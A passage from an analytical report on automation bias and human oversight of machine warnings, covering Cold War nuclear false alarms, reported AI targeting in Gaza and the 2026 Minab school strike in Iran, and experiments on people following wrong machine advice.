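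People acted on the warning in ways they could reverse. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, then shut them down when the screen cleared. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no threat. Starting engines does little harm if an alarm is false and may save the bombers if it is true, so it makes sense on much weaker evidence than a launch would.

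Such precautions could still be dangerous if the other side detected them. After the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters later asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could appear on Soviet warning screens and start a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, an unnamed official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

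The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, about as long as an intercontinental missile takes to arrive. Staff spent most of that time finding the source of the numbers. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the staff had decided that the data were wrong, and asked whether the staff could have dealt with a real attack that began during that confusion. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

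Engineers added a program to catch the error, and NORAD kept running the system in the same configuration to find the cause. When the fault returned on 6 June, the program failed and the bomber crews started their engines again. Investigators blamed a circuit that cost 46 cents, although Brown told Carter in July that NORAD couldn't make it fail again in tests. NORAD then changed its test messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings, and gave its staff a display of outgoing messages. Strategic Air Command told its duty officer that, under most conditions, NORAD's warning had to be compared with the direct sensor data before the crews were alerted.

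### What Petrov could check

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow where staff checked satellite warnings before forwarding them. An alarm indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and the number of reported launches then rose to five. Petrov reported the alarm as false.

In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out that the satellite, an American missile field in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line when the alarm sounded. High clouds over the field could have caused it by reflecting sunlight into the satellite's heat sensors. They called this explanation a guess, since they had no record of the clouds. The year after the alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began watching the same fields from a different angle with a second satellite, which supports their explanation.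 The second satellite had the same type of sensor, but sunlight couldn't reflect off the clouds into both satellites at once.

A semi-official Russian history also mentions a serious false alarm that year, but dates it to July. Petrov's own later account is the main source for what he thought and did in the bunker. There is no particular reason to disbelieve him, but no published log shows when he decided or what he knew then.

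Petrov's best-known reason for judging the alarm false was that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. This plausibility check used information that didn't come from the satellite. Its strength depends on how often a real attack would look that small at first. Suppose, using invented figures, that one real attack in ten would show five missiles or fewer at that stage, compared with nine false alarms in ten. Seeing only five would then make the odds of an attack nine times lower. That is useful evidence, but a large attack could also begin with a few detections, and Petrov saw the count rise from one.

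He also distrusted the satellites, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The Soviet Union had brought them into its command system only that year, so he had good reason to expect errors. But expecting errors in general didn't let him determine whether the alarm was wrong that night.

Physics Today also reports that ground radar showed nothing unusual. But radar can't detect missiles until they rise above the horizon. Forden and colleagues put Soviet warning time at up to 15 minutes with radar alone and perhaps 30 with satellites, so the radars would have shown nothing for roughly the first 15 minutes of a real attack. If Petrov decided within that time, he had no independent measurement to rely on.

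The political context made the alarm more believable. The United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet leaders feared that a coming NATO exercise might be cover for an invasion. Petrov had reasons to doubt the alarm but, at least at first, he lacked sensor data comparable to what the Americans had in 1980.

Petrov probably wasn't the last safeguard against a nuclear war. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the warning, and Soviet plans relied mainly on retaliating after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory. Forden and colleagues were less sure how a launch would have been ordered at the time. They thought the warning might have gone to the General Staff automatically, in which case Petrov's report mattered as advice to people who had already seen the warning.

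### Accidents and near misses as evidence

Accident reports are good at showing how an error happened. Investigators traced the 1980 alarm from a circuit to a false number and then to bomber crews starting their engines. The Vincennes tapes showed that the crew was wrong to remember the airliner descending. One well-documented case proves that a particular failure can happen and often suggests how to prevent it.

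These reports can't show how often operators trust machines too much, because inquiries are held only after something goes wrong. Even if every accident involved a person who trusted a false label, operators might have been right to trust their displays thousands of other times. Calculating a rate would require a count of those occasions, which the operators' organisations seldom keep.

Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the important clues look more obvious than they were. Petrov's reasoning about five missiles seems wise because no others followed. If the five had been the first of hundreds, an inquiry might have called the same reasoning reckless.

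People can also misremember which false alarm an event belongs to. Robert Gates, a former White House official, wrote in his memoirs that national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski received a call about 2,200 missiles at three in the morning in November 1979. Kimball dates the call to 3 June 1980, which seems more likely because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and produced missile counts full of twos.

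The people under investigation supply much of the evidence and have reasons to present it favourably. Brown wrote that NORAD's staff couldn't immediately recognise the November warning as false, but a month later NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had thought it very probably false almost from the start. Two Pentagon memoranda written on the same day in March 1980 conflict on whether an operator in Australia set a switch wrongly or received the wrong order. Brown wanted to be "brutally honest internally" about the June failures but to fix them with little publicity. Petrov believed that Soviet investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for equipment rushed into service, an account that also suited his own interests.

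Official judgments of the danger also differ. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to nuclear war in June 1980. The GAO testified five years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The two statements are compatible, since alerting bombers too early falls far short of launching missiles, but they give very different impressions.

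Near misses partly correct for the lack of successful cases. In some of them, people rejected a false indication, so researchers can compare them with the shootdowns to see what the people who doubted the indication had that the others lacked. In the American alarms, they mainly had direct access to other sensors and a way to prepare without firing.

Near misses are also more common than disasters, so they reveal patterns sooner. *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979) recorded an alarm on 3 October 1979, when one of three West Coast radars reported "with high confidence" a submarine missile heading for the sea off Oregon. The radar had detected an old rocket body falling from orbit. Brown found the handling of the November alarm reassuring, but after three more false alarms in May and June, the alarms looked like a problem with the system rather than a freak accident, and he told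 Carter that the situation was "very serious".

The record of near misses is incomplete. NORAD's spokesmen guessed that equipment produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of such incidents before June 1980. Official accounts also differ on whether the false alarm of 6 June 1980 led to a threat assessment conference. The GAO lists one for that date, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a White House memorandum written that day, records that the staff kept the alarm below that level.

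Brown took the November alarm as evidence that human judgment could override computer mistakes. But according to the National Security Archive's summary of his work, the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan saw signs of deeper flaws in the command system, and argued that the same error might have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

These alarms also cannot show how well the staff would have recognised a real attack, because none came. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at the sensors would have been right every time. The Patriot crews of 2003 faced real missiles as well as false alarms, so dismissing every warning would have left their own side undefended.

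## AI targeting systems in Gaza and Iran

Most of what outsiders know about AI targeting in Gaza and Iran comes from unnamed officers and officials who talked to reporters, whereas the shootdowns and the nuclear false alarms left data tapes, test results and named witnesses. We call these unnamed sources' claims *leaked*. A claim is *official* if a government or company makes it on the record, and *journalistic* if reporters work it out themselves from satellite images, documents or interviews. A claim of any kind is also *disputed* if someone in a position to know denies it.

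### How Lavender reportedly scored people

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They described Lavender as a program that scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

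According to this leaked account, developers gave the program data on known militants, and it learned which features they had in common, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with another militant. It then scored everyone else by the same features. Officers chose a cut-off, and people who scored above it became potential targets. The cut-off changed during the war, and when it was low, the list included police officers and civil defence workers, whose communications can resemble those of militants. At its longest, the list had about 37,000 names.

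The figure of about 10 percent error comes from the same officers. They said that intelligence staff had checked several hundred of the names by hand and found 90 percent of them correctly linked to Hamas, and that the army then let officers treat the list as sound without examining the data behind each name. This is at least the right kind of figure, because it gives the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged. (The "99 percent accurate" alarm discussed earlier told its crew something else, the share of missiles it detected.)

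If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Gaza had roughly 2.3 million residents, so the program would have wrongly flagged fewer than two in every thousand people who weren't militants. That rate would be low for most software, but it still produces thousands of errors because nearly everyone the program scored was not a militant.

The 10 percent error rate is doubtful for several reasons. A sample of 300 names with 10 percent errors is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 14 percent. More seriously, the check covered only one version of a list that kept changing. Names just above the cut-off have the lowest scores on the list, so their error rate could be much higher than the average. If 5 percent of the 27,000 highest-scoring people were misidentified, 23.5 percent of the other 10,000 would have to be misidentified for the whole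 list to average 10 percent. And a link to Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police, doesn't make somebody a lawful target.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The sources said the only required check for suspected junior militants was that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in those roles. An officer could check this by listening to a recording of the person's voice.

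The check used information that could contradict the score, but the only mistake it could catch was a woman on the list. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong. If half of those 100 are women, removing them cuts the error rate from 10 percent to about 5. If only ten are women, the rate falls to about 9 percent. Most of the typical mistakes the officers described would pass the check: a policeman, a relative, a man with the same name as a militant, or someone using a militant's old phone.

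### What 206 hours of review would mean

At the reported 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours, so ten officers working ten hours a day could finish in just over two days. At 20 minutes a name, they would need about four months. A serious review by the same number of officers would have slowed the bombing, but the Israeli military could have assigned more people or accepted fewer strikes.

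The 206 hours is a calculation, 37,000 names at 20 seconds each, and not a record of time spent. No source said that officers reviewed every name, and the 20 seconds applied to junior suspects; staff spent longer on senior commanders. The total also leaves out the time other people spent finding the person, choosing a bomb and estimating how many civilians were nearby. It can't be converted into a number of deaths, because being on the list did not mean a person had been attacked.

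### The Israeli denial and later reporting

In a statement that The Guardian published in April 2024, the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It said Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives approved for attack. It also said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

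Part of this is compatible with what the officers said. A database can contain scores calculated by a learned model, and analysts may not have done what the directive required. The flat denial of any predictive system is harder to accept. Soon afterwards, The Guardian reported on a recording from February 2023 in which the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, told a conference at Tel Aviv University about a machine-learning tool that found members of armed groups by their resemblance to known members. He was describing fighting in 2021, but he had no reason to invent the tool. In December 2024, Elizabeth Dwoskin of The Washington Post also described Lavender as giving people a percentage score, and reported that senior officers had argued over whether AI recommendations were getting enough scrutiny.

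Other reporting suggests that the software was less decisive than Abraham's headline implies. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, on the first day of the war, commanders had authorised mid-ranking officers to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike, even when the target was an ordinary fighter. Under that rule, many civilians would have died even if the target list had been perfectly accurate.

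A later leak also bears on the 37,000 people Lavender reportedly marked as suspected militants. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed 47,653 people as members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 it recorded about 8,900 of them (19 percent) as dead or probably dead. The military said the figures were wrong but gave no others. If the figures are roughly right, being listed did not usually lead to being killed. However, the database may not be the one Lavender produced, and it would not count people killed alongside a target.

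The claim that Israel used some tool to score people therefore seems well supported. The error rate and the 20 seconds are based on far fewer people's accounts, and the Israeli military has published nothing that would let anyone check them.

### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. The fullest account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that the newspaper carried in September. Its main claims are leaks from officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

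The school stood on land that once belonged to a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Satellite images showed the school and the compound as one site in 2013 and separated by a fence by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. By 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times, an image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. American records still classified the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

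*U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an earlier Bloomberg report, says that at least one analyst noticed the changes to the building and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that wasn't connected to the official targeting database. Commanders never received the remark. Others reviewed the building several times in the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

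That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and staff often have to update it by hand. Congress's audit agency criticised it in 2020, and its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Los Angeles Times reports that when relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there.

The Los Angeles Times cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials were using seven-year-old images. The images' age can't be the whole explanation, because images from 2019 should have shown the walls, the separate entrance and probably the pitch. Either nobody looked closely at them, or those who did interpreted what they saw according to the site's existing label. The New Indian Express, summarising the Bloomberg investigation, says that confidence in the military classification stayed high at every stage.

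The White House wanted an overwhelming first blow, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Staff had days beforehand to work on the targets, so this rate doesn't measure how long they spent on each one. Even so, officials told the Los Angeles Times that the order had left too little time to finalise targets.

Two possible checks on the target may not have happened. Commanders can order "target vetting", an optional review of the intelligence behind a target, including any new images. Central Command vetted targets before the war, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* notes that it's unclear whether this target was vetted. The Pentagon's specialists in avoiding civilian harm didn't look at the site, according to the Los Angeles Times. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut Central Command's team of them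 from ten people to one, and planners chose not to involve the specialists. It's uncertain whether such a review would have exposed the mistake.

### How many people died

Published counts differ, partly because the same number has meant different things.

| Who gave the count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as of July | 182 | 168 |
| Iran's Press TV, in November | 168 | 123, aged 7 to 12 |
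| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | at least 157 | the vast majority |
| Bloomberg, in September | more than 150 | at least 123 |

*US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) gives the July figure of 168 children and 14 teachers. The 168 was probably an early count of all the dead that was misreported as children, though this is a guess. The November figure comes from *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), a summary of the Iranian broadcast by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian casualties, also counted at least 95 wounded. Bloomberg's June report had put the dead at nearly 200. Apart from the July figure, the counts of children range from 120 to 123.

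The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. By June, according to Airwars, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base. An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times.

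### What staff expected Maven to do

Project Maven began as a Pentagon programme for detecting people and vehicles in images and video with AI. The Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, now combines more than 150 kinds of data for commanders and helps them plan strikes. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Minab site was entered into Maven with its classification uncorrected and was among the targets the system recommended for the first day. Preparing such lists used to take staff hours, but Maven reduced much of that work to minutes.

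Nothing published so far shows that an AI model picked the school in Minab. Earlier reports cited by The Decoder say that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, was built into Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but they don't connect Claude to the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said officially that AI helps his staff process information while humans decide what to attack, according to The New Indian Express. Even if that was true of Minab, it doesn't show how much the humans contributed to the decision.

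Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, though it isn't clear why. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake.

Both statements may be accurate. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government was mainly responsible for data quality, but that users of tools like Maven often understand these tools in ways the contract doesn't support. A contract allocates blame after an error, but it doesn't help an officer who has never read it and sees a target record on the screen with nothing marked as wrong.

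After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, a person familiar with the matter told the Los Angeles Times. The person said the functions had already caught some anomalies. The change suggests that such a check was technically possible and would have been useful. It doesn't prove that Palantir had promised one earlier, and outsiders can't tell how many stale records the new functions miss.

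### Were people and data to blame, and not AI?

The case for blaming people and data is strong. The wrong classification was already years old when the war began. Human analysts had reviewed the building repeatedly without correcting the classification, and the one who recorded the change used a tool that didn't feed the targeting database. Officials set the pace and cut the staff who might have asked about civilians.

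American forces had made much the same error without AI. In May 1999 a B-2 bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because intelligence officers had worked out the wrong location for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told Congress in July 1999 that none of the databases used to validate targets had the embassy's correct address. The planners checked for protected buildings at the site, found none listed, and went ahead with the strike.

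CNN's reporting, which Aydogan summarised in July, strengthens this case. Three people told the network that the Pentagon's target-development platform had flagged some Iranian records for rechecking, and that commanders set the alerts aside to move faster. Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more dangerous targets first and left fixed sites for later. One source described the data as "obviously old info".

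If so, some of those involved had a warning, so they didn't assume the record was sound because no warning appeared. The two accounts are compatible if commanders saw alerts in one system while staff further along the process saw only what Maven displayed, but neither set of sources has publicly explained how the alerts and Maven were connected. The officials may also be describing different failures or protecting different colleagues.

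An alert is easier to ignore when it appears on a large share of the target list. If nearly every fixed site in Iran carried a warning that its data were old, the warning on the school's record would have done little to distinguish it from the others. But so many warnings would have been strong evidence of a problem with the list as a whole. The sensible response was to recheck the fixed sites before striking them, or to postpone the strikes that weren't urgent, since buildings don't move and strikes on them can usually wait a few days.

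The remaining criticism of the software is mostly about speed. Maven made it possible to assemble a very long list quickly, so each reviewer had more records to check and less chance to question any one of them. Officials in the inquiry blamed overreliance on AI, among other causes. But a slower process might not have saved the school, since analysts who had years to find the error had missed it too. On the evidence published so far, the bad record looks like the main cause and Maven a contributing one.

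### The report on a Chinese ship's cargo

In the war's other well-known AI error, the software did supply the false information. As described earlier, CNN reported in September 2026 that a chatbot had mistaken a Chinese ship's cargo for parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources, so the whole account rests on leaks.

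The four sources in Report.az's *AI-generated report nearly triggered US operation on Chinese ship* (2026) don't all support every detail. All four said the military had moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and one of the others said aircraft were already in the air. The claim that the AI-generated report "almost started a war" comes from one person and is a judgment about what China would have done.

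The analyst worked for Special Operations Command and started from information about the ship's cargo manifest. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says that the chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts before reaching its conclusion. A claim drawn from all these sources would have looked well supported to a reader. The sources may all have been accurate, since the mistake CNN described was misidentifying the material.

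According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, officials familiar with the government's AI systems said there was no single standard for checking the systems' output. AI had also put the report into the standard intelligence format, which readers were used to trusting, presumably because other analysts normally write and review such reports. Officials learned that a chatbot had been involved only shortly before the operation.

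CNN couldn't find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and the Pentagon didn't respond to its questions. It is also unclear what made officials look again, which matters most for judging human oversight. If a routine rule required a second look before any boarding, the safeguard worked, though late, but if someone just happened to feel uneasy, the same report might get through next time.

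### When no warning passes for a check

If staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag bad records, they could have taken the absence of a flag to mean that the records had passed a check, even though the software had run no such check. The Tornado's crew were in a similar position in 2003, with a dead IFF set and no warning light. This kind of omission error is unusual because the automation normally looks for a problem and misses it, whereas at Minab, by the officials' account, nobody had set the software to look for bad records.

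Staff who rely on a check that doesn't exist can be far too confident in their target records. Suppose 200 of 1,000 records are outdated, and staff believe the software flags 90 percent of outdated records and never flags a good one. If they were right, it would flag 180 records and leave 820 unflagged, 20 of them outdated, so an unflagged record would have about a 2 percent chance of being outdated. If the check doesn't exist, the chance is still 20 percent. The lack of a flag then has a likelihood ratio of 1, because good and outdated records are equally certain to go unflagged.

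An unflagged record looks the same on screen whether or not the check is working, but the full list can reveal the difference. In this example, a working check would have produced about 180 flags among 1,000 records, so a planner who saw none should have suspected that nothing was checking them. An officer with only ten records would have less evidence, because even a check that worked well would produce no flags about one time in seven. Supervisors could test the check by adding a few records they know are stale and seeing whether the software flags them.

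People can also treat the absence of an objection as confirmation. Intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all handle a target, and each may assume that an earlier reviewer would have objected if the site were a school. A lawyer who is told that a building is a naval headquarters will ask whether attacking a naval headquarters is lawful. The lawyer's approval then looks like further confirmation that the building is a headquarters, although the lawyer never checked.

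The ship fits this pattern fairly well. A report in the usual format with no caveat suggested that someone had done the usual analysis. Lavender fits it less closely, because its reported problem was a positive claim, a score, that officers had no time to question. The similarity is in how the record of a review could later be read. An officer who listened for a man's voice and raised no objection had, on paper, reviewed the target, and a later reader could take that as agreement that the man was a militant.

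The automatic checks Palantir has added will help with stale records if they are any good. They could also make staff more likely to trust a record when Maven shows no warning. Staff who wrongly assumed that Maven looked for inconsistencies may look less themselves now that it does, even for mistakes the new checks can't find. Maven could reduce this risk by listing the checks it ran on each record and the date of the newest image it used. A note such as "No image since 2019" is much harder to mistake for approval than a blank space.

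### What leaks and journalism cannot show

Nobody outside the American military can calculate Maven's error rate. One known mistake among more than 1,000 targets sets a minimum of about 0.1 percent, but the public doesn't know how many other targets were wrong. Minab became known because more than a hundred children died there, and a strike on an empty warehouse based on an equally outdated record would have attracted little attention. Without error counts from comparable campaigns planned by hand, it is also impossible to tell whether Maven made mistakes more or less common. Experiments, including one with Israeli personnel, can at least compare how people judge the same case with and without a machine's advice.

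*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi 2026) argues that no evidence supports the claim that Maven made American targeting more accurate or less harmful. Shabibi is right that those who make this claim should support it. But a rise in deaths after the military adopted AI wouldn't show that AI caused the rise, because the number of strikes, the places attacked and the rules on civilian risk may also have changed.

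Reporters may not even know which strikes involved AI. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, a farm labourer called Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The U.S. military rejected his claim, so the men's status is disputed. According to Shabibi, Maven's part in the attack came out only years later. Until then, any comparison of strikes with and without AI would have counted this one as a strike without AI.

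The case also shows that knowing AI was involved explains little. Maven seems to have correctly detected a vehicle, but somebody then had to conclude that it was hostile, and the published account doesn't reveal what the commander saw or knew. Similarly, the leaks about Minab describe what staff expected of the software but not what the school's record looked like on their screens. Maven's logs might show whether an alert reached anyone in the final stages.

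Leakers choose what to reveal, and most have some stake in the result. A Pentagon official may prefer to blame a contractor's product or a rival office, and Palantir has a business to protect. An Israeli officer who approved strikes in 20 seconds may find it easier to say that the machine decided. Having a stake doesn't mean they lied, and some of Abraham's sources described their own conduct in ways that reflected badly on them. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg also said there were limits on how much they could share, so important facts may be missing regardless of anyone's motives.

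The amount of coverage can also be misleading. Newspapers in Singapore, Israel, Azerbaijan and India reported the story of the Chinese ship, but all of them took it from CNN. Much of the reporting on Minab likewise goes back to Bloomberg's sources. CNN's sources are a second group, though the two may overlap. Ten articles repeating one leak provide about as much evidence as one article, as with the analyst's ten items that all repeat a single report.

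The Pentagon's inquiry could resolve some of these questions. Investigators submitted it to Central Command in April 2026, and officials have described it as all but complete for months. In mid-October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, in The Straits Times, reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completing it. But a Pentagon official said the investigation was still going on, in which case the 30 days would not have begun.

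## Experiments and surveys on following machine advice

In an experiment, researchers choose which advice is wrong and can count how often people follow it, which no outsider can do for the strikes in Gaza or Iran. The drawback is that participants know their choices won't kill anyone.

### Machines that are nearly always right

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students operated a simple flight simulator and monitored a set of gauges. Half the students also had a computer that alerted them when a gauge needed a response. The gauges were always right, and the computer was usually right. When the computer missed an event, the students who had it responded only 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the computer made a recommendation that contradicted the gauges, students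 followed it about two-thirds of the time.

In 2004 Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, applied this line of research to urgent military decisions. She argued that people who have accepted a computer's solution tend not to look for evidence against it, and that time pressure makes this worse. She advised against high levels of automation in military command and control, where conditions keep changing and no decision aid is perfectly reliable.

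People seem to miss more of a machine's mistakes when it rarely makes any. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made "significantly more" automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The volunteers who monitored engine gauges in 1993 showed the same pattern.

An unreliable aid can lead to more bad decisions than an accurate one even when people follow a smaller share of its errors. Suppose an accurate aid is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 and people follow 80 percent of its errors, while an inaccurate aid is wrong in 20 cases out of 100 and people follow 40 percent of its errors. The accurate aid leads to 1.6 bad decisions per 100 cases and the inaccurate one to 8. A researcher who reported only the share of wrong advice that people followed would make the accurate aid look twice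 as dangerous as the inaccurate one.

### A second opinion on an aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants looked at pictures of military aircraft and decided whether they belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. They could tell from the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In the ten test rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds, and part of the aircraft was hidden.

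After most answers, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, recommended an identification, and the person could keep or change their own. In about one round in nine there was no advice, and the first answer stood. Horowitz and Kahn described the teammate either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being in testing, and they randomized whether its recommendation was right.

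People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn examined how this varied with a person's background in AI, which they measured by how much people knew about AI, had heard about it and had used it. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that people with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat more background and 16 percent for those with the most. They compared this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

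The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks. Horowitz and Kahn counted every change of answer, including changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so the peak in the middle shows more reliance but not necessarily excessive reliance. The top of the scale also depends on few people, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly.

Most people were also bad at the task. They got an average of 2.65 out of 5 practice rounds right, or 53 percent, barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to accept advice from a well-tested machine. But participants couldn't tell from the description that the advice was right only about half the time, whoever gave it. In a choice between two answers, such advice has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no information about which answer is correct.

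In some respects, people responded sensibly to what they were told. Those who got every practice round right changed their answer after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with more than 25 percent for those who got none right. People with above-average trust in AI followed a well-tested algorithm more readily than an untested one, while those with less trust paid little attention to how much it had been tested. People followed human analysts most when the analysts were well trained, but they preferred an AI still in testing to a human still in training.

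### West Point cadets and wrong advice

For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test in May 2025 to cadets at West Point, which trains U.S. Army officers. They invited all 529 students on a required international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

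| Measure | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 52% | 77% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 11.7% | 8.5% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier AI rounds | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | 3.9% (20 of 516) |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
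| "Algorithm aversion", as a share of all easier AI rounds | 45.1% (718) | 44.4% (229) |

The civilians followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 percent of all rounds, about twice as often as the cadets, who did so in 3.9 percent. These figures understate how often people follow wrong advice when they receive it, because they include rounds in which the AI was right. The adjusted figures use only rounds with wrong advice, so they are a better guide to how people respond to a machine's mistakes. They control for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and trust in AI. Their uncertainty is considerable, with a 95 percent interval of 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the civilians.

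Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. Their analysis gives little support to the explanation about AI, since neither background in AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice. However, the analysis tested only for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier survey. Being a cadet did matter, but the reason could have been motivation, familiarity with aircraft or a habit of sticking to decisions.

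The groups also differed in ways that the adjustment doesn't cover. The civilians came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter much, because the aircraft task hadn't changed and most people still know little about AI. That seems reasonable for the skill of recognising a tail, but less so for people's willingness to believe a machine.

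They also present the cadets as better calibrated because the cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for an "extensively tested" adviser as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Paying attention to testing is sensible in real life, but the researchers had made both advisers equally unreliable, so the cadets were responding to a reputation that the adviser's performance didn't justify. An air-defence crew that trusts a system because the Army says it passed its tests is relying on reputation in much the same way.

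The bias figures cover only the five easier rounds. In some of the harder ones, one of the three features was completely hidden, so nobody could have checked the advice. Kahn and colleagues reasonably left the harder rounds out for this reason, since following advice you can't check isn't clearly a mistake. The 8 and 18 percent figures therefore describe people who could check the advice against the picture in front of them. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no such picture, and their position was closer to that of people in the excluded rounds.

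### What the aversion figure counts

Kahn and colleagues conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias, and equally common among cadets and civilians, but the published counts don't support this. They define aversion as rejecting correct advice, which a person can do only if their first answer was wrong. Yet their 45 percent figure for aversion seems to include people whose first answer was correct, who got the same answer from the AI, and who kept it.

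The arithmetic supports this. The 702 civilians each had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in about four-ninths of them, or roughly 1,560 rounds. The study's total is 1,592, so it must include nearly all of those rounds, whether or not the AI disagreed with the person. The AI was right in about half, or some 796. If the civilians rejected correct advice in 718 of those, their first answer must have been wrong at least 90 percent of the time. Guessing would have been wrong only half the time. The cadets' count has the same problem. Their first answer would have been wrong in at least 229 of about 258 rounds, or 89 percent, although they got 77 percent right in practice.

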